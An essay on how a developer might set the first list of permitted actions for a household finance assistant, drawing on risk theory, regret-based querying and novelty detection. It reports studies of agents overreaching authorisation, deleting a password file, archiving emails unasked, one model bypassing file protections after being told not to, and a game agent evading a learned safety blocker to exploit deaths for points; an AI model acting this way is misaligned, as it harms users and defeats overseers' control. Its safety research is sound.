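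The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, quoted in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), traces the principle to the idea that a choice should be justifiable to each person it affects. If a user who has lost 2,500 euros asks why the assistant gambled with their money, "we didn't know you would mind" is a poor answer. But "we didn't know you would want it" is not obviously a better answer to a user who missed a bargain because the assistant did nothing. The difference may be that the money belongs to the user, so the assistant needs their agreement to spend it but not to leave it alone. If so, the argument weakens once the user has asked the assistant to look after the bills, because leaving them alone is then also a failure to do what the user asked.

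Buchak has been looking for a deeper basis for giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. The abstract of her July 2026 talk connects risky choices for one person with the division of benefits and burdens among several people (Buchak 2026). Someone who thinks the worst-off person in a group has a special claim might give similar weight to the worst thing that could happen to a single user. But her *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) argued in the other direction, from an intuitive principle about risk to the conclusion that the interests of the worse off matter more. Someone who doubts the risk principle will therefore want independent support for the claim about fairness.

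A weaker form of the conclusion can hold without the disputed premise. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare choosing a default to choosing between two tuberculosis tests, one of which misses more sick patients while the other wrongly flags more healthy ones. Which test is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how many people are in each group. In the lottery experiments by Holt and Laury that they cite, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, 13% to 29% were neutral and 6% to 15% sought risk. If the two kinds of mismatch are equally harmful, these figures favour some caution, but far less than the most cautious reasonable attitude involves.

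A better reason to start narrow is that a user who finds the list too short can lengthen it later, while money sent to a fraudster may not come back. Even a risk-neutral user should want to wait a little if little is lost by waiting and the assistant will soon know more. This argument gives gains and losses equal weight, but it depends on the missed opportunity coming up again and on somebody actually lengthening the list.

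### A proxy for the user or a tool off the shelf

How much the user's attitude to risk should count also depends on what the agent is for. Thoma distinguishes three views of choosing for another person. On the *permissive* view, the person choosing may use any rational attitude to risk, including their own. On the *required* view, they must use one particular attitude, whatever the other person prefers. On the *deferential* view, they must follow the other person's attitude as far as they can discover it. Buchak's principle is deferential when we know the other person's attitude and otherwise requires caution.

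Clatterbuck and colleagues turn these views into two models of an AI agent. A *proxy* represents its user and tries to take the risks they would take. An *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude to risk that its developer has set or tightly limited, and the user chooses from a menu, much as a small investor chooses a conservative, moderate or aggressive fund. Users can predict a proxy because they know themselves and it resembles them, while a tool is predictable because its developer has tested it and published its record.

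The proxy and tool models lead to different first lists. A proxy's list is a provisional estimate of one person's wishes, which the agent should revise as it learns. A tool's list is part of a tested product, and a user who wants a longer one might switch to a different version. The assistant is a bit of both. When it writes email in the user's name, people will take its words as the user's, so it ought to resemble a proxy. When it pays the electricity company, nobody is judging its character, so a well-tested standard list would do.

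Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool. Measurements of people's attitudes to risk vary with the method and the setting, so an agent that tries to learn those attitudes precisely may learn noise. They suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then assigning each user to one of five broad classes. In their illustration, the agent gets someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The agent can then adjust to feedback, but only within the area the feedback came from, so feedback about investments would not affect its choices about health.

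Asking one question on the first day weakens the first premise with little effort, because the developer learns something about the user. But the developer learns rather little about the user's attitude to payments. Someone who likes to arrive at the gate as it closes may still check every bank statement, and the developer won't learn that from months of good feedback on email. The developer could sensibly use the score to choose among several first lists that are all safe enough for a cautious user, and wait for evidence about payments before permitting anything more.

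The developer may also have reasons to refuse a user's preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car whose user likes to drive 30 miles an hour above the speed limit. They argue that the developer should not adapt the car to that preference, because other people bear the risk. The first list therefore needs an outer limit that user feedback cannot move, even if the agent is otherwise a proxy.

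### Choosing the first entries

A developer who wants a cautious list can choose its entries by four criteria: whether the user can undo the action, how much it could cost, whether most users accept it, and whether a trusted human already does it. The table applies these criteria to the assistant, with answers for an imagined user.

| Option | Can the user undo it? | Worst likely loss | Do most users accept it? | Does the user already do it? |
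|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an email | Yes, before sending | A few minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay the usual electricity bill | Usually | One month's bill | Probably | Every month |
| Renew the home insurance | Sometimes | One year's premium | Probably | Every year |
| Cancel an unused subscription | Not always | Whatever the account held | Hard to say | No |
| Pay a new payee | Rarely | The whole amount | No | Case by case |

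Reversibility is the most useful of the four, because it limits the damage even when nobody foresaw the mistake. But a mistake can only be reversed if someone notices it in time. A 14-day refund window can close before a user who checks the account once a month sees the purchase. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving the user a ledger of the agent's actions, and they say that actions the user can only review afterward should be easier to reverse than those that need approval beforehand. Whether an action belongs on the first list therefore depends on how soon the user will see the ledger, as well as on what the bank allows them to reverse.

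Stakes are easier to write down, since any developer can set a limit in euros, but any limit is a little arbitrary. Buchak mentions the common criticism that, under precautionary rules with thresholds, a tiny change in circumstances can produce a very different instruction. An assistant that pays a bill of 99 euros without asking and stops at 101 has the same problem. This is tolerable if the assistant only asks a question when a bill crosses the limit, but much less so if it flatly refuses. Money can also be a poor measure of the stakes, since cancelling a subscription that costs 3 euros a month may delete ten years of photographs.

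Before the first user arrives, a developer's only evidence about people is what most users accept. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving agents common-sense default preferences, such as assuming that users would rather the agent didn't spend their money. Where the user has said nothing specific, they suggest leaning towards the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. The riskier an option is, the less its popularity supports putting it on the list. Buchak allows an average attitude to guide a choice only so far as it gives real evidence about the person concerned. She contrasts risk with ice cream, where vaguely remembering that a friend once chose vanilla is reason enough to buy him vanilla. Even if nine users in ten are happy for an agent to pay new payees, the tenth may lose a great deal.

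What a trusted human already does is a more specific guide. If the user has paid the same electricity company from the same account for six years, the agent can copy that without needing to know much about the user's attitude to risk. It can also copy what a bookkeeper or spouse does for the user. Copying can go wrong because people act on things they don't write down. The user may have paid every gas bill on time except the one for the month when the meter was broken, but an agent that has learned "pay the gas bill" would pay that one too.

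Reversibility and stakes indicate how bad a mistake would be, and general acceptance and human precedent help estimate how likely one is. An entry is a good candidate if severity and likelihood, taken together, are small. Drafting email and paying the usual electricity bill clearly qualify, and paying a new payee clearly doesn't. The subscription is uncertain on nearly every criterion and should wait. The insurance is harder to judge because the table covers only what happens if the assistant acts.

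### When doing nothing does harm

Cautious designs usually fall back on inaction. Under Byrnes's rule, for instance, doing nothing is always acceptable, and people must keep the agent away from jobs where inaction would be dangerous. For a household assistant, those jobs are not always obvious.

Suppose a user's home insurance premium is due on Friday, but the user is on a long flight and hasn't answered the assistant's question about paying it. If the assistant does nothing, the policy may lapse, and the user would have to pay for the damage if a pipe burst the following week. If it pays the premium, the worst likely result is that the user wastes 300 euros because they had meant to change insurers.

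Some philosophers criticize the Precautionary Principle, which calls for serious measures against any serious harm that nobody can rule out, for ignoring the risks of the precautions themselves. *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality* (2023) gives an everyday example: someone who goes for a walk may trip, but someone who stays at home slightly raises their risk of heart disease. In the carpool example, fixing the seatbelts is the obviously safe choice only because being late is harmless. It would no longer be obviously safe if a passenger were on the way to hospital.

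The Risk Principle favours paying the premium over doing nothing, because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes and a lapsed policy can lead to a very bad one. Suppose that doing nothing carries a 1 in 500 chance of an uninsured loss of 50,000 euros, and that paying carries a 5% chance of wasting the 300-euro premium. A risk-neutral user counts these as losses of 100 euros and 15 euros. For the most cautious reasonable user, with $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, they are about 250 euros and 36 euros. Paying is better for both users, and the cautious user gains more from it.

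Inaction can also become more harmful as the user comes to rely on the agent. In the first week, the user still checks every due date, so an assistant that does nothing leaves things as they were. After the assistant has paid ten bills without trouble, the user may stop checking, which makes doing nothing about the eleventh bill more dangerous than doing nothing about the first, even though the list hasn't changed. Stopping halfway through a plan can be worse still, for example if the assistant has emptied a savings account to cover a payment but hasn't yet made it.

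The developer has to choose a fallback for each kind of job. For most invoices, the assistant can wait. For an insurance renewal with a deadline, it could pay last year's insurer if the amount is about the same and the user hasn't replied by the last day. If no fallback is acceptable, the assistant should tell the user at the start that it won't handle that job, so the user continues to keep track of it.

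### Putting a price on the list

A simple formula makes the cost of a narrow list easier to discuss. Let $\Pi$ be all the plans open to the agent and $\Pi_W$ the plans that use only options on the whitelist $W$. As before, $V$ measures what the user really values. The cost of the list is the value of the best plan overall minus the value of the best plan within the list:

$$C(W) = \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}[V\mid\pi] \;-\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi_W}\mathbb{E}[V\mid\pi].$$

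The best plan that uses only listed options can't be better than the best plan overall, because an unrestricted agent could choose it too. Adding an option to the list can narrow the gap between the two or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the assistant has three kinds of work in a month. Handling ten household bills saves the user 3 euros' worth of trouble per bill, or 30 euros in total. Cancelling an unused subscription saves 15 euros. The insurance is as above, so the expected cost is 100 euros for leaving it unpaid and 15 euros for paying it without asking. The assistant can also draft a reminder about the insurance, which the user sees in time four times out of five and then deals with correctly.

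With every option available and the user at home, the best plan is to pay the bills, cancel the subscription, send the reminder, and pay the premium only if the user doesn't respond. The insurance part is worth $100 - 0.2 \times 15 = 97$ euros, and the whole plan is worth $30 + 15 + 97 = 142$ euros. If the user is away and sees no reminders, the insurance part falls to 85 euros and the whole plan to 130.

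| First list | Cost, user at home | Cost, user away |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar and email drafts | 62 | 130 |
| The same, plus household bills | 32 | 100 |
| The same, plus bills and the insurance | 15 | 15 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 |

The shortest list costs much less when the user is at home, because a reminder achieves most of what a payment would. In general, asking lets an agent with few permissions get close to the result of one with many, as long as somebody answers. These figures don't include the user's time. When the user is away, about two thirds of the shortest list's cost comes from one missing entry, the insurance.

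The formula assumes that the agent finds the best plan, whereas a real agent picks whatever its own criterion ranks highest. Write $M(\Pi)$ for the value lost through its mistakes when it can use every option, and $M(\Pi_W)$ for the value lost when it keeps to the list. The net benefit of having the list is then

$$M(\Pi) - M(\Pi_W) - C(W).$$

Suppose that, with every option open, the assistant has a 2% chance each month of paying the forged invoice for 2,500 euros and a 10% chance of cancelling a subscription whose loss costs the user 100 euros. Its mistakes then cost an average of 60 euros a month. Suppose this falls to 4 euros if it may pay only household bills, and to 5 if it may also pay the insurance renewal. Compared with having no list, the list with only the bills leaves the user $60 - 4 - 32 = 24$ euros better off when they are at home and 44 euros worse off when they are away.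 A list that also includes the renewal leaves them 40 euros better off in both cases. With these invented figures, the renewal therefore belongs on the first list even though it is the largest payment there.

By the same calculation, an agent can do better with fewer options, whenever the mistakes a restriction prevents would have done more harm than the plans it rules out would have done good. How much an agent loses from a restriction can also differ between models, as it did with the strictest gate in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, although that gate used forecasts instead of a fixed list.

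A developer can estimate part of $M$ by testing before release. Shavit and colleagues suggest testing an agent separately on each subtask or, if there are too many to cover, starting with high-risk ones such as financial transactions. They warn that rare errors compound over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step plan fails about 18% of the time. The first list might therefore reasonably allow single payments but not a task with many steps, such as moving the user's accounts to another bank.

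These estimates change as the agent learns. Feedback can reduce the mistakes it would make with options outside the list, but the good plans that the list rules out remain just as valuable. The list has become too short when preventing the remaining mistakes is no longer worth more than having those plans available.

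## Noticing that an option is new

The agent asks about an option only if it recognises that the option falls outside its whitelist. Recognising a new option is easy when the user connects a payment tool, because the tool's name isn't on the list. But an option can also be new while its name stays the same.

| What is new | Example | What a fixed list of names does |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | The user connects a payment tool | Stops the agent |
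| The situation | The usual electricity bill arrives while the user is disputing it | Allows the payment |
| The meaning of a permission | After an update, the "pay" command can also send money abroad | Allows the payment |

A fixed list therefore reliably catches only new tools. More detailed entries help with new situations if somebody foresaw the detail that matters, but usually nobody did. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, describe a user who asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files are rubbish, but a third holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted that file. The user had asked the agent to delete files, so a "delete files" entry would have permitted this too.

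### When an update widens a permission

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a *schema*, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The user approves the tool once, but its developers may release a new version every few days.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real example from Desktop Commander, which has a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the agent could give this tool a command and a time limit. In version 0.1.35, it could also choose the shell, which is the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, so the new version was compatible by the usual software standard. But a rule about which commands are safe in one shell may not hold in another.

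A survey of eight products that connect agents to tools or check such tools found none that asks the user to approve a tool again when its schema widens, although the behavior of two products remained unclear. VS Code, for instance, ties the approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the update.

A study of 604 releases of 39 tool servers found 580 schema changes that kept every old request valid. Of these, 412 let the agent send something it couldn't send before. Most of the additions were probably minor, but at least 76 changes added or widened an input that determines what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. These changes were concentrated in a few servers, so they don't give a rate for tools in general.

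An agent that asked again after any change to a tool's definition would have asked 2,004 questions across all the servers over the 21 months of releases, 807 of them about changes to a title or description only. Asking only after changes to the schema would have meant 1,197 questions. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when the new schema may admit something the old one didn't, which would have meant 645. Asking only when old requests stop working would have meant 617, just 28 fewer, and would have missed all 412 widenings.

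These rules don't help if a tool's behavior changes while its schema stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 59 tools repeatedly over eleven weeks, keeping the version numbers constant, and found that seven tools' responses had changed. The official registry of MCP servers doesn't reveal such changes because it keeps no versions of tool definitions (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026).

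To detect altered tools, Chen and colleagues record a tool's responses to sample requests when it is approved, then later repeat a secret random selection of those requests and compare the responses. In a trial with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks contaminated by altered tools from 15 of 16 to 9, without making the agent less successful. But a tool that gives the right responses while secretly copying the user's messages still passes. The method is also poorly suited to payment tools, since each sample request would move money unless the bank offers a test mode.

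### Inverse reward design

A new situation is harder to detect than an update because there aren't two versions to compare. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) approaches the problem by considering what the designer had in mind when specifying the agent's goal. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, over dirt rather than grass where possible. She writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores routes, and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered.

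A robot that takes the formula literally will cross the lava if that is the shortest route. Inverse reward design treats the formula as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that designers tend to write formulas that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, and works backwards from the formula to the goals she might have had.

In the mathematics, the score of a route $\xi$ is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features of the route, such as cells of each terrain, and $w$ gives each feature a weight. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights the engineer chose, $w^*$ for the ones that express what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ for her test environment. Then

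$$P(w^*\mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of the routes that her formula produces in the tests, and $\beta$ measures how good a designer the robot assumes she is. $P(w^*)$ is the probability the robot assigned to $w^*$ beforehand, and $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adjusts for the other formulas she could have written.

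No route in the tests crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in $\tilde\phi$ and for every route that enters $\tilde Z$. Changing the lava weight in $w^*$ therefore doesn't change the fraction, so her formula is no evidence about lava, even if it explicitly gives lava a weight of zero.

The robot then draws a sample of weights $w_i$ from this distribution and picks the route whose worst score is highest:

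$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

Suppose that reaching the target adds 10 to the score, each cell of dirt subtracts 1, and the engineer's formula gives lava a weight of 0. A short route crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, and a long route crosses six cells of dirt. The sample contains three possible weights for lava.

| Route | Lava = −20 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +20 | Average | Worst |
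|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over lava | −13 | 7 | 27 | 7 | −13 |
| Long, over dirt | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The literal robot takes the short route, by 7 to 4. So does a robot that averages over the three possibilities, because its doubts about lava cancel out. Only the robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route. (Some of the agents that come with formal guarantees, and that defer to a mentor, are pessimistic in a similar way.)

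A worst-case score also needs a zero point. Choosing one is the same decision as choosing a baseline policy, and it determines what the robot does when it is unsure. The robot tends to stay where it is if the starting position counts as zero under every possible goal, and tends towards what it did in the tests if its average behaviour there counts as zero. The second choice worked best in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' preliminary comparison, though they expected the best choice to depend on the situation.

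They tested the method in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In two simple versions, the robot had ready-made terrain indicators. One version added lava, and the other had two sensors that agreed in training, but on lava one indicated grass and the other indicated target. In two harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers per cell with no indicator for lava, and the designer's formula came only from examples of dirt, grass and target.

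Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took their reward function literally. The method still worked well when the formula used the 50 numbers directly, but all the robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier could label lava as target before planning began. The assistant could fail in the same way. If its only categories are "household bill", "new payee" and "subscription", it will file the disputed electricity bill under "household bill", and worst-case planning will detect no risk.

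Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this. The method also requires that the possible goals include something close to the true one. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes only that the robot can start with a probability for each possible goal and update it. Listing the possible goals and their probabilities is manageable for four kinds of terrain, but nobody knows how to do it for everything a user might want from an assistant.

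### When a concept comes apart

In the two-sensor experiment, two signals that had always agreed began to differ. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls the general problem *model splintering*, which happens when the features or concepts behind an agent's goals break down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people marked "happy" and unsmiling people marked "sad", then gains the ability to change those words. Its reward could now apply to either the smile or the word, since the original pictures fit both.

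The assistant could face the same problem when its user moves house. Until then, "bills from the electricity company" and "electricity the user owes money for" matched the same bills. Then a bill arrives for the old flat, covering the month after the user left.

A conservative agent would stop here. Armstrong wants the agent to continue through *concept extrapolation*, which means generating several candidates for what the concept could mean now and working out which one extends it properly. This is sometimes trivial, since a car painted a new colour is still a car. But there can also be several good answers, as when the old notion of temperature led both to the physicist's quantity and to how hot something feels.

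One of his findings helps with noticing novelty, even for someone who doubts the rest. Suppose every picture in a training set shows the same digit twice, one above the other, and the system has to name the digit. It could rely on the top digit, the bottom one, or any curve in either. If it later sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, but not which one to name. Similarly, before paying anything, the assistant could learn from emails about the move that the two ideas of an electricity bill no longer cover the same bills. The user would then only need to choose between them.

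In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, an essay partly about Byrnes's proposal that the agent do nothing when no action is clearly acceptable, Armstrong argues against merely stopping or asking. He points out that an action can look ordinary but work in an extraordinary way. For example, an AI might make an unremarkable video to persuade somebody of something reasonable, but choose colours that hypnotise that particular viewer. Similarly, an agent that asks has to know when to ask. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it is vital if there is a cat between the robot and the wall. Armstrong thinks an agent can judge this much more easily if it already knows what people value, and he doubts that it can do so otherwise.

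A commenter replied that one person can help another in this way without knowing how the other's values would extend to every new case. Armstrong answered that this works because both are human, and that it would fail with a sufficiently alien being. The commenter suggested learning how the alien thinks first, and being very conservative until then.

That reply seems right for the assistant's early period. To ask about the cat, the robot must have learned that people care about cats, but not how this owner would weigh the cat against a scratched wall. A system trained on human writing has learned plenty about what people care about in general. Armstrong's programme was also far from finished at the time of the interview. He and his colleagues had tested it on image classification, and he thought experiments, more than theory, would show how far concepts can be extended safely.

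An agent can't settle some cases by extrapolation. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut concludes that the agent should detect such situations and ask for help.

Detecting novelty was hard even in a simple video game. Plaut and his collaborators used an agent that had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level, which it did about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask a mentor to take over, and compared rules for when it should ask. Some sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than asking at random. A simpler rule, asking when the agent gave no action a high probability, did better.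 So did asking with a small fixed probability at every step, but only because running to the wrong place did no harm in this game.

### How well current systems recognise the limits of a task

An assistant built on a language model can use its general knowledge to judge whether an action belongs to the task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested models as *guardrails*, which check each proposed action before it is carried out. Each model saw the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and had to label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. The paper compared the models' answers with human labels for 324 actions.

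Most of the actions came from ordinary desktop tasks or from proposals that a model had generated to be off-task or unsafe. Another 58 came from tasks in which the researchers kept the instruction the same but changed the environment. One of these tasks puts an old tool in a new situation. The user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser now also holds history from other sites, which the agent should keep.

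| Guardrail | Accuracy, all 324 actions | Accuracy, 58 actions in changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 43.1% |
| DeAction (with Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 58% | 46.5% |

The scores in the right-hand column are worse than they look, because 31 of those 58 actions were allowed and a guardrail that approved everything would have scored 53%. Gemini scored lower than that. Its other published scores imply that it recognised nearly all the allowed actions in this group and correctly labelled at most two of the 27 others. Its high overall score may also overstate its ability, because Gemini had generated the proposals behind 217 of the 324 items. With only 58 actions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, but nothing in these results suggests that the models notice new situations.

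In complete tasks, the guardrail made little difference. Without it, an agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini checking each action, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guardrail stopped the other two. The agent had completed one of those two safely without the guardrail.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, though as agents rather than as guardrails. In a typical case, a user asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and its settings. Setting the models to reason more hardly changed the average (19.1%, against 19.3% with less reasoning). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures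 misled the agents more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%).

The researchers built the tasks around 44 real cases of overreach, so one in five isn't the rate to expect in everyday use. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used more typical material. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through, had one model play the user and the tools, and observed how another continued. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most serious overreach, three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. But the behaviour under test occurred between 1% and 94% of the time, depending mostly on the situation. We therefore can't infer much from a low average about how an agent will act when the payment tool becomes available.

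Agents overreach much less when their instructions state the limits. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the instructions said what the agent was allowed to touch. It overreached in none of the runs with that statement and in 17.1% of those without it. This is good evidence for giving an agent an explicit list, since following a stated boundary is evidently easier than inferring one. But agents still can't be relied on to obey. In Lim and Neo's tests, Kimi K3 kept bypassing file protections after it was explicitly told not to, although the other two models stopped.

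### Missed novelties and false alarms

Any detector can miss an option that is new in a way that matters, and the agent then acts as if it had permission, so the whitelist gives no protection. A detector can also stop the agent over an option that isn't new in any way that matters, which makes the user answer an unnecessary question.

If the user always answers correctly, the agent should ask whenever

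$$p\,L > q,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user would object to the action, $L$ is the loss if the agent goes ahead anyway, and $q$ is the cost of a question. Suppose a question costs the user 50 cents' worth of attention. A possible loss of 2,500 euros then justifies asking at a probability of 1 in 5,000. For a 60-euro bill the threshold is 1 in 120, and for a calendar entry that would cost a euro to put right it is 1 in 2. A detector with a single threshold for all three will ask too often about calendars or too rarely about large payments.

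The formula treats each question separately, but too many false alarms can lead the user to skip questions, including the necessary ones. Suppose the assistant takes 200 actions a month, two of which need a question. A detector that misses 10% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest will ask about 12 questions a month, about 10 of them unnecessary. A more sensitive detector might miss only 2% but raise false alarms on 30%, which means about 61 questions. If the user reads all 12 questions but only half of the 61, the first detector protects them in 90% of the cases that need a question and the second in 49%.

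As with mistakes in the whitelist itself, users notice an unnecessary question much sooner than a wrongly permitted action, so a developer who adjusts the detector in response to complaints will tend to make it less sensitive. To counter this, the developer can add new items to a test copy of the user's account, such as a disputed bill or a "pay" command that now covers more than it did, and count how many the detector misses.

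## Asking the user, and what an answer teaches

An assistant that notices a new option can ask the user about it. But the user will answer only so many questions, so the assistant has to choose them well and then work out how much each answer permits. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) is the closest thing to a formal version of the whole proposal, and it is mainly about choosing the questions.

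### Choosing questions by regret

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, and the others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows the layout but not which of these changes the user would mind.

It describes the world by *features*, such as the state of the carpet or the position of a box. A feature is *free* if the robot knows it may change that feature, *locked* if the robot knows it must not, and *unknown* if the user hasn't said. The robot treats unknown features as locked, so the free features work as a whitelist of effects. It then chooses its questions in four steps.

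1. Find the best plan for every possible combination of answers. Only the features that these plans change are worth asking about.
2. List the possible queries, each covering $k$ of those features, where $k$ is as many as the user will put up with.
3. For each query, find the situation in which the robot would most regret not having asked a different one.
4. Ask the query for which this worst regret is smallest, then plan again with the answers.

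Write $Q$ for the features in the query and $F$ for the unknown features that the user would in fact allow the robot to change. After the answers, the robot may change the features that are in both. Let $u(Q,F)$ be the value of its best plan at that point. The query it should ask is

$$Q^*=\arg\min_{Q}\;\max_{Q',\,F}\;\big[u(Q',F)-u(Q,F)\big],$$

where $Q$ and $Q'$ each contain $k$ features.

Suppose a 400-euro boiler repair is due on Friday and the user's current account holds only 150 euros. The assistant may pay the repair firm from the current account, but the user has said nothing about the savings, the credit card, new direct debits or an unused subscription. The assistant can ask about two of these.

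Drafting an email to ask the firm for more time needs no permission and is worth 2 euros to the user. Paying by card is worth 8, and paying from savings is worth 9. Paying from savings and setting up a direct debit is worth 10, because the firm gives a small discount. Cancelling the subscription wouldn't free enough money by Friday, so the assistant has no reason to ask about it.

| Query | Value if the user allows savings and direct debit | Value if the user allows only savings | Value if the user allows only the card | Worst regret |
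|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings and direct debit | 10 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Savings and card | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Direct debit and card | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

None of the three queries has a larger regret in the other possible situations. The assistant should therefore ask about the savings and the card, even though its best plan needs the savings and the direct debit. If it asked only about its best plan, a user who wanted to leave the savings alone could never offer the card.

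Looking at the worst outcome instead of the worst regret wouldn't help here, because the user might refuse everything, leaving the assistant with the email whatever it asked. Regan and Boutilier had already compared the two criteria for questions about rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Plans chosen by regret did much better than plans chosen for their worst outcome, and the remaining regret could also indicate when to stop asking.

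Regret doesn't account for how likely each situation is. Suppose the probability that the user would allow an option is 0.95 for the savings, 0.9 for the direct debit and 0.5 for the card. Asking about the savings and the direct debit would then be worth 9.5 euros on average, compared with 8.8 euros for the savings and the card. A new assistant doesn't have these probabilities, which is the main argument for using regret at the start.

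Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 simulated grids of six by six squares, each with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. The method found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A greedy method did about as well as theirs when the query covered very few carpets or nearly all of them, and fell furthest behind when ten carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four. The tests measured the quality of the queries without anyone answering them.

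The robot also had a complete model of how its actions would change the world, which an assistant handling someone's finances would lack. But shortcuts in choosing the question don't make the agent less safe, because a poor question only wastes the user's time. The agent still changes only features it knows are free to change.

A more serious difficulty is that "free" means free to change in any way. If the user says the savings are free, the assistant is allowed to empty the account. Zhang and colleagues suggest finer categories, such as *revertible* features, which the agent may change if it restores them by the end. The user could then let the assistant borrow from the savings until payday. Each extra category makes planning harder and gives the user more to think about.

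### When every plan needs permission

The boiler case had a fallback that needed no permission. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider an agent with no such fallback. The agent asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted plan or can prove that none exists.

Suppose a builder whom the user has never paid wants a deposit today. The assistant could use the savings or the card, but either way it has to pay a new payee. It estimates that the user will allow a new payee with probability 0.5, the savings with 0.6 and the card with 0.6. Asking about the new payee first takes fewer questions on average, because a no rules out both options. In the paper's example, which uses these figures, the average is 1.7 questions, compared with 2.24 if the assistant starts with a question that will probably get a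 yes.

Finding the ideal order is slow, taking about 41 seconds of computing per question with 14 unknown features. The paper's shortcuts were much faster and nearly as good, but they require a probability for each feature, so they suit an assistant that has already learned something about its user, or at least about users in general.

### Vetoes and a learned blocker

The user can also give feedback unprompted, by stopping the agent when it is about to do something bad. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch agents learning to play Atari games. Whenever an agent was about to cause a predefined catastrophe, the human substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the human was replaced by the *Blocker*, a neural network that had learned to imitate the human's decisions.

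| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes too near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defences | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not learned from, including one trained to seek out the catastrophe.

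The Road Runner figure comes from a second attempt. In that game, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of level 1, where points are easier to get than on level 2. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to block this because the position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

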